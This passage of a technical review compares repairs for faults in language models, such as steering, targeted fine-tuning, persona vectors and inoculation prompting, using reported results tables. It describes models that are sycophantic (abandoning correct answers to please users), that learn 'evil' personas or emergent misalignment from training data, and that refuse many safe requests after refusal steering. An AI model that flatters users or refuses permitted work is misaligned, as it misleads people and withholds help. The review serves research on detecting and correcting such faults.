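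That can't be the whole explanation, because most pairs do have matching signs. The comparison also leaves out how later layers transform a direction after the developer adds it, and two directions that start at right angles may not stay that way. For refusals, where the check would be most useful, similarity to the refusal direction correlated at only 0.01 to 0.24 with the measured effect in three versions of the test. A low similarity is therefore poor evidence that steering is safe.

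### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues' own forecast follows the direction through the network. It uses only ordinary answers from the unsteered model, between about 1,300 and 2,000 of them, and has two parts. The first is a matrix W that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer. The second is a probe r for each behaviour, a direction that indicates how strongly the behaviour is present at the later layer. The forecast is

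effect of steering i on behaviour j ≈ (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

The forecast uses the steering direction for the steered behaviour and the probe for the affected behaviour, so swapping the two behaviours gives a different forecast, as it should.

The method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease for 68% to 78% of the side effects it ranked in the largest tenth. Always guessing the more common direction was correct for 50% to 58%. A simple list of the behaviours that steering usually changes most was better at identifying the largest changes, but compiling such a list requires measuring side effects first. A developer could use the predictions to decide what to test, but they are wrong too often to replace testing.

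Forecasts of how steering sparse-autoencoder features will affect a model are similarly useful but uneven. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan measured how consistent each feature's effect was and how much it disturbed other features. Simple statistics could partly predict both. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor was how crowded a feature's direction was by other features' directions, while in Pythia-70M, disturbance depended most on the feature's direct influence on the next token. Choosing features with good forecasts improved both measures in GPT-2 small. It reliably improved only consistency in Pythia and reliably reduced only disturbance in Llama 3.1 8B, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another.

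### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same task

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares 23 methods using SteerScope, a set of tests with 15 metrics. Yang and colleagues ran the tests on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method is meant to make the model bring a given concept into its answers. One metric scores how well the concept comes through, and eleven measure side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the question, MMLU scores, mathematical ability, social bias, needless refusals and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The other three measure how well a method works in other languages and with less or different training data.

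Yang and colleagues averaged the eleven side-effect metrics and plotted the average against success at expressing the concept. The baseline was a short instruction, written by another language model and placed before the question. On both models, every activation method that made the model express the concept more strongly than this prompt did also had more side effects. The most effective method, A-PSR, raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but worsened the side-effect metrics by an average of 12% of each metric's range.

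The conclusion does not depend much on how one weights the metrics. In more than 99.8% of a million random weightings, no other method beat the prompt on both success and side effects. When nearly all the weight was on a few metrics, this still held in 89% of weightings for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

The comparison with fine-tuning is less one-sided. This table shows results on English prompts, with every score out of 2 and each adjustable method at the strength that gave its best overall result. "Relevance" and "fluency" are losses compared with the original model, so lower is better:

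| Method | 2B: concept gain | 2B: relevance | 2B: fluency | 9B: concept gain | 9B: relevance | 9B: fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
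| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

LoRA clearly beat steering with the standard difference of averages. On the smaller model, it achieved more than three times the gain with about the same loss of relevance and much less loss of fluency. But A-PSR did better than LoRA on the larger model, with a far higher gain and nearly identical losses. A-PSR adjusts the strength of its steering directions from token to token. It is still activation steering, since the model's own weights stay fixed, but its directions must be learned by training, unlike the difference of averages.

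Full supervised fine-tuning looks worse than LoRA here, mainly because its answers strayed further from the question. That result deserves less weight because, to save computing time, Yang and colleagues trained and tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, compared with 50 for the other methods. Only 13 to 15 of the 20 were suitable for the test in the table. The researchers also ran LoRA and full fine-tuning at a single setting each, so we can't tell whether a gentler version would have kept the answers more relevant.

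The task differs from most repairs because its training examples bring in a concept whether or not it suits the question, so doing the task well requires some loss of relevance. A developer who wants shorter answers doesn't have to make them less relevant.

Side effects often grew when the researchers changed the language of the prompts. On the smaller model, the difference of averages expressed its concepts about as strongly in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61. LoRA's rose too, from 0.30 to 0.47. Testing a repair only in English could therefore understate its side effects.

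Steering has an advantage when examples are scarce. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compared LoRA with SKOP, a steering method that restricts its changes to protect the model's attention, on Llama 3.1 8B. With the small sets of examples typical of steering, LoRA was less effective than SKOP at making answers truthful and reduced the model's general ability more. The paper presents this as a case study, not a full comparison with fine-tuning. SteerScope supports part of this result, because LoRA needed more data than the difference of averages to approach its full effect.

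### Steering refusals with a single feature

An experiment from 2024 shows how badly a well-chosen feature can behave. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more dangerous requests. They looked at which features were active while it refused one such request, tested the candidates, and clamped the most effective one to 10 or 12. They also tried a system prompt advising the model to consider safety:

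| Repair | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

It is unsurprising that the steered model refused more safe requests. Its worse performance in mathematics is more surprising, because the researchers found no case of it refusing a benchmark question; it got more of them wrong. Strengthening a feature for Western philosophy could do even more damage, so the problem isn't specific to refusal. Steering Llama 3.1 8B toward refusal did less damage, with its MMLU score falling from 68.0% to 59.1%.

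O'Brien and colleagues used a fairly small autoencoder and suggested that a larger one might provide more precise features. They also proposed steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as potentially unsafe. This would leave most ordinary questions unaffected, but the repair would then depend on the classifier.

Later work confirms that the choice of feature matters greatly. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the selected refusal feature gave the highest refusal rates on unsafe prompts in both models tested, while a random feature nearly eliminated refusals. So a random feature is not as harmless as the random directions in Ong and colleagues' control, perhaps because the model uses the feature.

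Jørgensen and Hansen improved steering in a Gemma 2 model by using labelled posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange to match features to topics, and by choosing a strength for each feature. On AxBench, an earlier benchmark that also asks models to include a concept, their method came close to LoRA but still trailed prompting. AxBench measures only the concept, fluency and whether the answer follows the instruction, so its scores would not show a drop in mathematics like Phi-3 Mini's. Steering can still damage capabilities. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered Gemma 3 12B with three features that seemed related to reasoning, one at a time. The model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%.

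### Steering only a few attention heads

The best case for precise steering comes from changing where the steering direction is added. Most methods add it to the residual stream, which combines the outputs of all earlier layers. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suspected that this also amplifies information unrelated to the target trait, so they looked for the components that first produce the trait and steered only those.

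Researchers made activation directions for six traits, including sycophancy, malice and humour, and tracked them through the layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each model, the direction changed sharply at one attention layer and then stayed stable. They calculated how much each attention head in that layer contributed to the trait's direction, and the same three heads stood out for all six. When a prompt had induced a trait, disabling high-contribution heads in the layers that controlled the traits sharply reduced it, but disabling random heads did not.

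The researchers then steered at five different places and used an AI judge's scores from 0 to 100 to compare how far they could change a trait while the text remained coherent. They strengthened and suppressed each of the six traits, making 12 tests per model. Steering the three heads gave the best result in 11 tests on Qwen and 9 on Llama. For example, when they made Qwen more humorous, the average humour score across the coherent range was 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with the residual stream after the MLP.

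All three exceptions on Llama came from strengthening harmful traits, so they matter less for a repair. This test is better evidence about localisation than Wang and Veitch's test of random heads because it compares side effects as well as success.

The study also found that the usual multiple-choice tests can miss serious damage to a model's writing. When the researchers steered the residual stream too strongly, the model's writing became incoherent, but MMLU scores for five of the six traits changed by no more than 0.5%. Each MMLU answer is a single letter, so a model can choose correctly even if it can't write a sensible paragraph. O'Brien and colleagues saw large MMLU losses with a different method, so developers need both multiple-choice and writing tests.

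Steering a few heads may be harder in larger models. In Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers instead of one. They didn't measure whether steering one trait through these heads changes the others, which would be worth testing because the same three heads serve all six traits.

### Writing steering into the weights

Steering normally requires extra code every time the model runs. A developer who releases a model for others to download can't rely on them to keep that code, but can write some kinds of steering into the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, explain the method. Let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream and d a steering direction of length 1. The new matrix is

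W′ = W + a·ddᵀW

The product ddᵀW gives the part of the matrix's output that lies along d, so a positive value of a strengthens that part and a negative value weakens it. If d = (1, 0) and the original output is (3, 2), setting a to 0.5 gives (4.5, 2), and setting it to −1 gives (0, 2).

The new matrix can't reproduce h′ = h + αv, which adds the same vector whatever the input. It only scales what is already there, so it can't introduce a behaviour the model wasn't going to show at all.

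Glass and colleagues used the method to make five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, give briefer answers. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data not meant to change answer length. The edit had cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61. The average was 69 tokens after supervised fine-tuning and 59 after reinforcement learning. Averaged across the models, the edit kept 73% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and all of it after reinforcement learning. Results after supervised fine-tuning varied widely between models. Three Llama models kept the whole effect, while the SOLAR model's answers returned to their original length. A second edit, which suppressed a behaviour, lost most of its effect after supervised fine-tuning but almost none after reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training used different data, so the results don't show that one preserves edits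 better than the other.

Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of an edit's change to the weights, even in runs where the old behaviour returned. The models must have recovered that behaviour in some other way, which the researchers did not identify. A developer therefore can't confirm that a repair still works by checking that the edit is still in the weights, and has to test the behaviour again.

Like Cheng and colleagues' study of locate-and-edit repairs, this one doesn't compare the repair with behaviour taught by fine-tuning, so it doesn't show which kind lasts longer. Steering at run time at least has a simple remedy, because the developer can calculate a new direction after each round of training.

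## For a fault of behaviour such as sycophancy, which repair does less damage?

Training a few chosen components has done less damage than training a whole model on the same examples. But in the two sycophancy experiments that allow a comparison, LoRA preserved abilities at least as well as training chosen components, and it doesn't require knowing where the fault is. Most of the models were small, and some of the studies did not measure general ability.

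### Why a behaviour may be hard to locate

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what the model's knowledge supports. A sycophantic model may give up a correct answer when the user objects, agree with any opinion the user states, or praise poor work. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because of this fault.

Researchers looking for where a model recalls Northgate's chief executive can start from the word "Northgate". Sycophancy has no such starting point, because it can appear in a conversation about anything and depends on the difference between what the user believes and what the model would otherwise have answered. Its forms may also rely on different components of the model. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) cites earlier research that traced sycophancy both to a late shift in the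 preferred answer and to a deeper change in the model's representations.

A successful repair is also harder to define. Users who object are sometimes right, so the model should keep its correct answers under pressure but give up its wrong ones.

### Path patching

*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied one form of sycophancy. The model answers a question, the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model gives a final answer. Llama 2 13B admitted a mistake almost every time and abandoned 81% of its correct answers.

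To find the attention heads responsible, they used a technique called path patching, which tests one head at a time:

1. The model reads a conversation in which the user doubts its answer, and the researchers record the output of every component.
2. The model reads a nearly identical conversation in which the user agrees with the answer, and they record the outputs again.
3. They return to the first conversation and replace one head's output with its output from the second. They hold all the other components at their recorded values.
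4. They measure how much this changes the model's preference for apologising.

Step 3 is the main difference from causal tracing, which lets later layers react to the restored activation. Path patching holds them fixed, so it measures only the head's direct effect on the answer. The measure of preference is

F = y(apologise) / (y(apologise) + y(stand firm))

where each y is the model's score for the first token of that reply, such as "Apologies" or "Yes". If replacing a head's output lowers F from 0.80 to 0.76, the head has an effect of 5%. One head in layer 31 of the 13-billion-parameter model had an effect of 5.1%, and another in layer 16 had an effect of 3.8%. Only about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect.

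Chen and colleagues checked the result by disabling heads in order of their effect, replacing each head's output with its average over conversations in which the user agreed. The rate of apologies fell from 100% to 18%, and accuracy after the challenge rose from 30% to at least 40%. The selected heads also attended about three times as strongly to the user's challenge as the other heads did. This is good evidence that the model uses these heads when it backs down, but whether they are the best place for a repair is a separate question, as Hase and colleagues found with facts.

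### Pinpoint tuning

Chen and colleagues then trained only the selected heads, a method they call supervised pinpoint tuning. They trained 64 heads in the 13-billion-parameter model, 32 in the smaller models and 192 in the largest. In the training examples, the assistant kept its correct answers when challenged, but apologised for its wrong ones and corrected them. For comparison, they trained all the weights on the same data.

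The table gives changes in percentage points. "Kept" is the share of correct answers that the model kept after a challenge, GSM8K is the school mathematics test and HumanEval tests programming:

| Model | Full fine-tuning: kept | Full: GSM8K | Full: HumanEval | Pinpoint: kept | Pinpoint: GSM8K | Pinpoint: HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | +58.8 | −10.1 | −14.0 | +59.1 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
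| Llama 2 13B | +65.2 | −8.6 | −4.9 | +67.8 | +1.6 | −2.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | +62.5 | −4.3 | −28.9 | +67.6 | +1.7 | −1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | +14.9 | −10.2 | −9.2 | +21.1 | +1.1 | +6.7 |

This comparison is fair to full fine-tuning in terms of efficacy, because the two repairs worked almost equally well on Llama 2 7B and pinpoint tuning worked better on the other models.

Full fine-tuning cut the 13-billion-parameter model's mathematics score by a quarter but left its MMLU score at 52.4%, so testing on MMLU alone would not have revealed the damage. Some of the other losses may be less serious than they look. On StrategyQA, a reasoning test with yes-or-no questions, full fine-tuning cut Mistral's score from 65.8% to 8.2%. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

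### Did finding the right heads matter?

Chen and colleagues also tried other ways of limiting the training on Llama 2 13B:

| Repair | Correct answers kept | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.9% | 64.2% | 33.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.1% | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Pinpoint tuning | 86.7% | 65.3% | 35.5% |
| LoRA | 79.7% | 66.0% | 37.9% |
| LoRA on the selected heads only | 86.2% | 66.7% | 36.9% |
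| Training 64 random heads | 74.1% | Not reported | Not reported |

LoRA preserved general ability slightly better than pinpoint tuning but reduced sycophancy less. The comparison included only one LoRA rank, so we don't know whether a stronger version would have matched pinpoint tuning at reducing sycophancy.

Training randomly chosen heads produced, on average over five selections, about four fifths of pinpoint tuning's improvement. Choosing heads by path patching therefore made the repair more effective and more consistent. But the random heads' scores on mathematics, which matter more for judging side effects, are missing. If training random heads also preserved mathematical ability, the protection would come from training few weights rather than from which weights were chosen.

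Chen and colleagues offer one more control as evidence that choosing which parameters to change matters. They kept a random 1.3% of the changes made by full fine-tuning and scaled them up to compensate for the rest. The mathematics score still fell to 26.9%. This is weak evidence, because the scaling is meant to reproduce the effect of full fine-tuning and presumably reproduced the damage too.

Neither repair did much to reduce forms of sycophancy that were not in the training data. In another set of tests, a user states a view on language research, philosophy or politics and then asks the model for its own. Llama 2 13B matched the user's view 83.5% of the time before the repairs, 80.7% after full fine-tuning and 81.3% after pinpoint tuning. A developer who wanted to fix sycophancy in general would say that both repairs failed to propagate.

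### Training 3% of the neurons

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, looked for sycophancy in the MLPs instead. They ran sycophantic and honest answers through two Gemma 2 models and used sparse autoencoders to extract features from several layers. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each feature a weight, to tell the two kinds of answer apart. They mapped these weights back onto the model's neurons and selected the neurons with the largest weights, about 3% of them. During fine-tuning, they set the gradients for all the other neurons to zero.

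The paper's "neurons" appear to be positions in the vector that enters and leaves the MLP, not the MLP's internal units. Training one updates the weights that read from or write to that position.

The researchers used the same three opinion tests. These are the percentages of sycophantic choices, so lower is generally better:

| Repair | 2B: research | 2B: philosophy | 2B: politics | 9B: research | 9B: philosophy | 9B: politics |
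| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.3 | 90.4 | 50.2 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 74.2 |
| Synthetic data | 49.3 | 79.7 | 49.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 74.6 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 89.8 | 90.4 | 50.1 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 74.0 |
| Selected neurons | 50.0 | 50.2 | 79.6 | 83.4 | 60.8 | 86.1 |

The "synthetic data" repair is ordinary fine-tuning on made-up examples in which the user's opinion has no bearing on the right answer.

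Training the selected neurons greatly reduced sycophancy on two tests but increased it on political questions in both models. The paper's text lists the political test among the improvements, but its tables show sycophancy rising. On another benchmark, the larger model became less likely to mirror the user's position but more accepting of delusional statements.

Even the two large improvements are hard to interpret. Each question offers a sycophantic choice and a neutral one, so a model could score 50% by ignoring the user's opinion or by picking at random. A capability test would help to tell these apart, but O'Brien and colleagues report no scores for general knowledge, mathematics or fluency. They acknowledge that training so few neurons can easily cause catastrophic forgetting, and they included a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original, but without those scores the study can't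 show that the repair affected only sycophancy.

The comparison with pinpoint tuning isn't fair either. That repair used examples of users challenging an answer, while the neuron repair used prompts in which the user states a false belief, which is closer to the tests. Chen and colleagues had already found that pinpoint tuning hardly affects these tests. The study also has no version that trains every neuron on the same data, though it does have one that selects neurons with a probe on the raw activations. The two probes picked out very different neurons, yet the smaller model's scores were much the same (50.3%, 54.0% and 86.4%), so the training data may have mattered more than the choice of neurons.

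### The same repair under a different prompt

The fairest comparison with ordinary fine-tuning comes from Mytsyk and colleagues, who used pinpoint tuning as a baseline for their own method. They gave SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, true-or-false questions with and without a user's misleading opinion, and counted how often the opinion changed the model's answer.

For pinpoint tuning, they used path patching to select 32 of the model's 576 attention heads. Disabling these heads reduced the preference for the sycophantic answer more than disabling 32 random ones, so path patching had found heads relevant to sycophancy. They then trained these heads with LoRA. The synthetic-data repair also used LoRA, but on the attention weights of every head. Both repairs used the same 1,600 examples.

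They tested each model with the prompt format from training, and with a new prompt that also asked what percentage of people would answer "true":

| Repair | Training prompt: answers changed | Training prompt: accuracy without opinion | New prompt: answers changed | New prompt: accuracy without opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24% | 97% | 26.6% | 91% |
| Synthetic data | 1% | 98% | 2% | 97% |
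| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | 99% | 19% | 76% |

The two repairs were about equally effective with the familiar prompt. With the new prompt, pinpoint tuning lost most of its effect and made the model worse at answering plain questions. Accuracy with the misleading opinion also fell, from 73% to 61%. The researchers could read all 100 of the repaired model's answers in each condition, so formatting was not the problem.

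Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that when only 32 heads learn from a single format, what they learn doesn't transfer. This is plausible, but the pinpoint run also used twice the learning rate of the synthetic-data run, which could have contributed. A drop of 15 questions out of 100 is unlikely to be chance, but each repair was trained only once, and another training run might give a different result. The study didn't test general capabilities, so it doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that pinpoint tuning preserves mathematical and programming ability.

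Their own method is reinforcement learning with a reward called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times and also predicts how common each answer will be. The main part of the reward is

log (actual share giving this answer / predicted share)

If 60% of the responses are "true" and the average prediction was 40%, each "true" response scores log 1.5, or about 0.4. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The idea is that repeating the user's opinion is not surprising enough to score well.

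This repair lowered the share of changed answers from 23% to 4% with the plain prompt and from about 26% to 7% with the prompt that asks for a prediction. When the opinion was left out, accuracy fell by two points with the plain prompt and stayed the same with the prediction prompt. The repair used about 80 times as much computing as the other two, so it makes most sense when correct answers are scarce.

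### Toxicity

For toxic language, the best evidence for targeted tuning comes from a method that keeps changing its target. Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IRepair*, repaired three older models with 0.8 to 1.6 billion parameters. For every batch of training data, IRepair first calculates how sensitive each layer is to examples of toxic text:

sensitivity = √ Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ)²

Here L is the loss on the toxic text, and the sum runs over the layer's weights wᵢ. IRepair then trains only the most sensitive layer on non-toxic versions of the same examples, and reselects the layer for the next batch. One version adds a KL penalty on ordinary text.

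These are averages over the three models. An automatic classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 100, and perplexity is on Wikipedia text, so lower is better for both:

| Repair | Toxicity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.6 | 17.1 |
| Training all layers on non-toxic text | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| DPO on all layers | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| IRepair | 8.0 | 18.6 |
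| IRepair with a KL penalty | 4.9 | 19.0 |

Imtiaz and colleagues did not compare the repairs at equal efficacy, but on average IRepair removed more toxicity and did less damage. One pair of repairs to the largest model was nearly equal in efficacy. Training all layers with the KL penalty reduced toxicity to 5.2, and IRepair with the penalty reduced it to 4.7. Perplexity rose from 17.4 to 20.1 when all layers were trained, but only to 18.2 with IRepair. The pattern was less clear in GPT-Neo, where some of the repairs that trained all layers had slightly lower perplexity than IRepair but left much more toxicity.

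When the researchers instead picked the most sensitive layer before training and trained only that one, average toxicity hardly fell (40.9). Adding the KL penalty made this work in the largest model, where one layer was 28% more sensitive than the next, but not in the other two. So a strictly local repair mostly failed, while the successful one could change any layer. Always training the least sensitive layer also failed, which suggests that the choice of layer matters, but the study did not test choosing a layer at random for each batch. It measured general ability only by perplexity.

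### Insecure code

The models in the emergent misalignment experiments were trained to write insecure code, but language models also write it without such training. Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, tested five models on six types of flaw and found that the same models could identify and explain the flaws when asked directly. Information about security was present from the earliest layers but had no effect until the final layer, where it competed with the demand for correctly formatted output. Adding a steering direction for each type of flaw reduced insecure code by up to 74%.

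The 74% figure is the best case, and it compares steering with making no repair, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning would do more damage for the same gain in security. *The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) reports that general code quality held up, but leaves open whether several directions would interfere with each other when a program has more than one risk. *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool* (Sandoval, 2026) also warns that other unsafe behaviours may not be so confined to one layer.

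Fine-tuning can change whether a model uses an ability as well as teach it a new one, and it does make code more secure. So the model's existing knowledge of vulnerabilities doesn't show, as Sandoval argues, that training on more secure code is aimed at the wrong target. In *GoodVibe* (2026), Thang, Wu and colleagues used gradients from a security task to select neurons in six models and trained only those. They report security gains comparable to full fine-tuning, with general ability preserved and over 4,700 times fewer trained weights. This is the closest thing to a comparison at equal efficacy for this fault, although training fewer weights is not itself evidence of fewer side effects.

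Security tests should also check that the code still works, since a program that does nothing can be perfectly secure. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, say that researchers who steer a model towards security must also measure whether its code parses and does its job. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) finds a separate direction for correctness and adds it to the one for security.

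### What the small-model tests support

The results for sycophancy and toxicity are good evidence against training all of a small model's weights to fix one behaviour, but weaker evidence for locating the fault first. LoRA on every layer preserved ability as well as pinpoint tuning in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and held up better under a new prompt in Mytsyk and colleagues'. IRepair beat training on all layers, but the IRepair paper did not compare it with LoRA.

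A more decisive experiment would train selected heads, random heads and a LoRA on the same examples until each model kept the same share of its correct answers. It would then test mathematics, programming and other forms of sycophancy under several prompts. It would also need larger models, because all the models in the sycophancy and toxicity experiments had 13 billion parameters or fewer, except for one Llama model with 70 billion.

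## Can knowledge of a model's internals keep retraining narrow?

Developers can also use knowledge of a model's internals to control what ordinary training teaches it. The best-known method adds an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. This has let a model learn new facts without hallucinating more, and it can prevent most emergent misalignment. But carefully chosen training data prevents emergent misalignment about as well and doesn't require looking inside the model.

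### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find a vector for a character trait. The developer supplies the trait's name and a short description. Software then generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, and takes the usual difference between the average activations. Most of the experiments used vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a vector to the model's activations made the model show the trait.

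The researchers then trained the models on data that induced these traits. Some of the data looked fairly harmless. For example, training on wrong answers to mathematics questions made a model more evil and sycophantic, as well as more likely to hallucinate. They tried two ways of using the vectors to counter this:

- Run-time steering subtracts the persona vector while the finished model is writing.
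- Preventative steering adds the vector during training and stops adding it afterwards.

Run-time steering reversed the changes but lowered MMLU scores, as steering often does. Anthropic reports that preventative steering limited the changes with little or no loss on MMLU.

### Why adding a bad trait can keep it out

Preventative steering, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine, adds a vector to a model's activations during training. Suppose the activations have a value of 1 along the evil direction, and the bad training examples would be most probable if the value were 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce 3. If the developer adds 2 during training, the total is already 3, so changing the weights to raise or lower this value would not reduce the loss. When the developer stops adding the vector, the value returns to 1. If the developer adds 4 instead, the total is 5,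 which is too high, so training changes the weights until they produce −1, and the finished model is less evil than it was at the start.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found something similar in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on evil answers without steering moved the model's activations 5.7 units higher along the evil vector than the original model's, while training with steering left the model's own activations 7.0 units lower than the original's.

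They also tested whether the direction of this push matters. They trained a model on evil answers without steering, but forced the part of the gradient along the evil vector to point away from evil. After one pass through the data, the model scored 0.5 out of 100 for evil, compared with 90.0 after normal training. Forcing the gradient towards evil during training on ordinary data gave a score of 97.7. Doing either along a random direction had no effect.

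### Learning facts without learning to hallucinate

The test most relevant to repairs involved teaching a model true facts. A model that has not seen in training that Daniel Okoro runs Northgate gives that statement a low probability, as it does an invented one. Training it to state unfamiliar facts may therefore make it more likely to make things up.

Members of the persona-vector team tested this with 1,000 facts that postdate Qwen2.5-7B's training data. They trained the model on 20 differently worded question-and-answer conversations about each fact, then tested it with a new wording. They also sampled ten answers to each of 20 questions designed to reveal hallucination and had another model score the answers from 0 to 100.

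Training raised recall of the new facts from 6%, which the model could reach by guessing, to 93%. It also raised the hallucination score above its original level of about 20. The researchers then applied each kind of steering at the strength that brought the score back to that level. Recall was 37% with run-time steering and 79% with preventative steering. Run-time steering also lowered the MMLU score substantially, while preventative steering preserved it.

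This is a good comparison because both repairs reached the same level of hallucination. With preventative steering, the model still learned about 15% less than it otherwise would have. The experiment also did not test whether the model picked up the logical consequences of the facts it learned, or whether learning them disturbed its knowledge of related facts.

Preventative steering may also work less well when the training data contains hallucinations. When Grant and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on such data, steering lowered its hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. They added the vector at one layer, whereas the fact-learning experiment added it at every layer, so the results are not directly comparable.

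### Does preventative steering damage general ability?

One reader of the original paper objected that its charts don't support its claim of little or no damage. In one chart, a steering strength of 1.0 cut the evil score by less than half, from about 90 to about 50, but MMLU also fell from about 58% to 50%, a large loss for a partial repair.

The researchers later tested steering on data that doesn't induce bad traits. In one preliminary run, they trained a model on correct medical answers while adding the evil vector at a strength of 3.0. The model scored 72.3% on MMLU, compared with 68.8% after the same training without steering and 72.4% before training. The share of medical answers with mistakes fell from 12% to 4% with or without steering. MMLU also barely changed in a fuller set of tests on Qwen2.5-7B, and steering lowered sycophancy and hallucination to nearly zero.

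These results are reassuring for a developer whose training data is mostly good, but they don't address the objection, which was about training on bad data.

### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, takes a different approach. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain that it removes a concept's representation instead of adding to it. If d is a direction of length 1 for the unwanted concept, removing it from an activation h gives

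h′ = h − (h·d)d

Later layers then receive nothing along d, so training can't lower the loss by using that direction. It has to fit the examples in some other way, preferably the narrow way the developer wants.

There is some evidence that this idea works against emergent misalignment. In the persona subspace study described earlier, blocking persona directions during fine-tuning prevented it.

But removing one direction may not be enough. In another test, Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the gradient along the evil vector and left the activations alone. The model became almost as evil as usual (89.6, compared with 90.0). This shows that a model can acquire a trait without any direct push along its persona vector. The test did not remove the concept itself, however, because later layers could still use the direction.

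### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting does something similar with only a prompt. The developer asks for the unwanted trait during training, then removes the request when people use the model. For insecure code, the system prompt might say "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The prompt already makes the bad answers more probable, so the weights need to change less to fit them. The educational control in the original insecure-code experiment worked similarly.

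*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained this way on insecure code did not show emergent misalignment under normal prompts. But the models had still learned it, since a system prompt saying "You are evil" easily brought it out, and even prompts that only mentioned writing code did so to some extent.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem with three kinds of bad training data. Misalignment could return when a system prompt merely resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it was innocent or meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers generally reduced this effect, as did including written reasoning, but neither eliminated it. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models.

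### How the two methods differ

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting seem to be two versions of the same trick, but Grant and colleagues found important differences. To compare them fairly, they used evil answers written entirely in capital letters. An ideal method would let the model learn the capitals without the evil. They chose a strength for each method that let through about half of the capitals:

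| Method | Evil score | Text in capitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.5 | 54.8% |

Neither method was very precise. Stronger versions removed nearly all the evil but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. MMLU can't detect this side effect, because it doesn't test what the developer wanted the model to learn.

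The methods differed more when the model was already evil before training. Compared with unprotected further training on evil data, preventative steering lowered the score by 61.0 points and inoculation prompting by only 0.7. Inoculation prompting worked better in another test that used one fixed prompt instead of rotating among three, but still much less well than steering. On this evidence, steering is the better choice for a developer trying to remove an existing fault.

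Inoculation prompts and steering also affected the loss differently. Inoculation prompts made the evil training answers more probable, which fits the usual explanation. Steering did this only at low strengths. At the strengths that protected best, it made those answers less probable, which fits the example where the developer adds 4.

Neither inoculation prompting nor preventative steering is better for every model. When Grant and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on evil data, its score was 0.9 with inoculation prompting and 55.8 with preventative steering.

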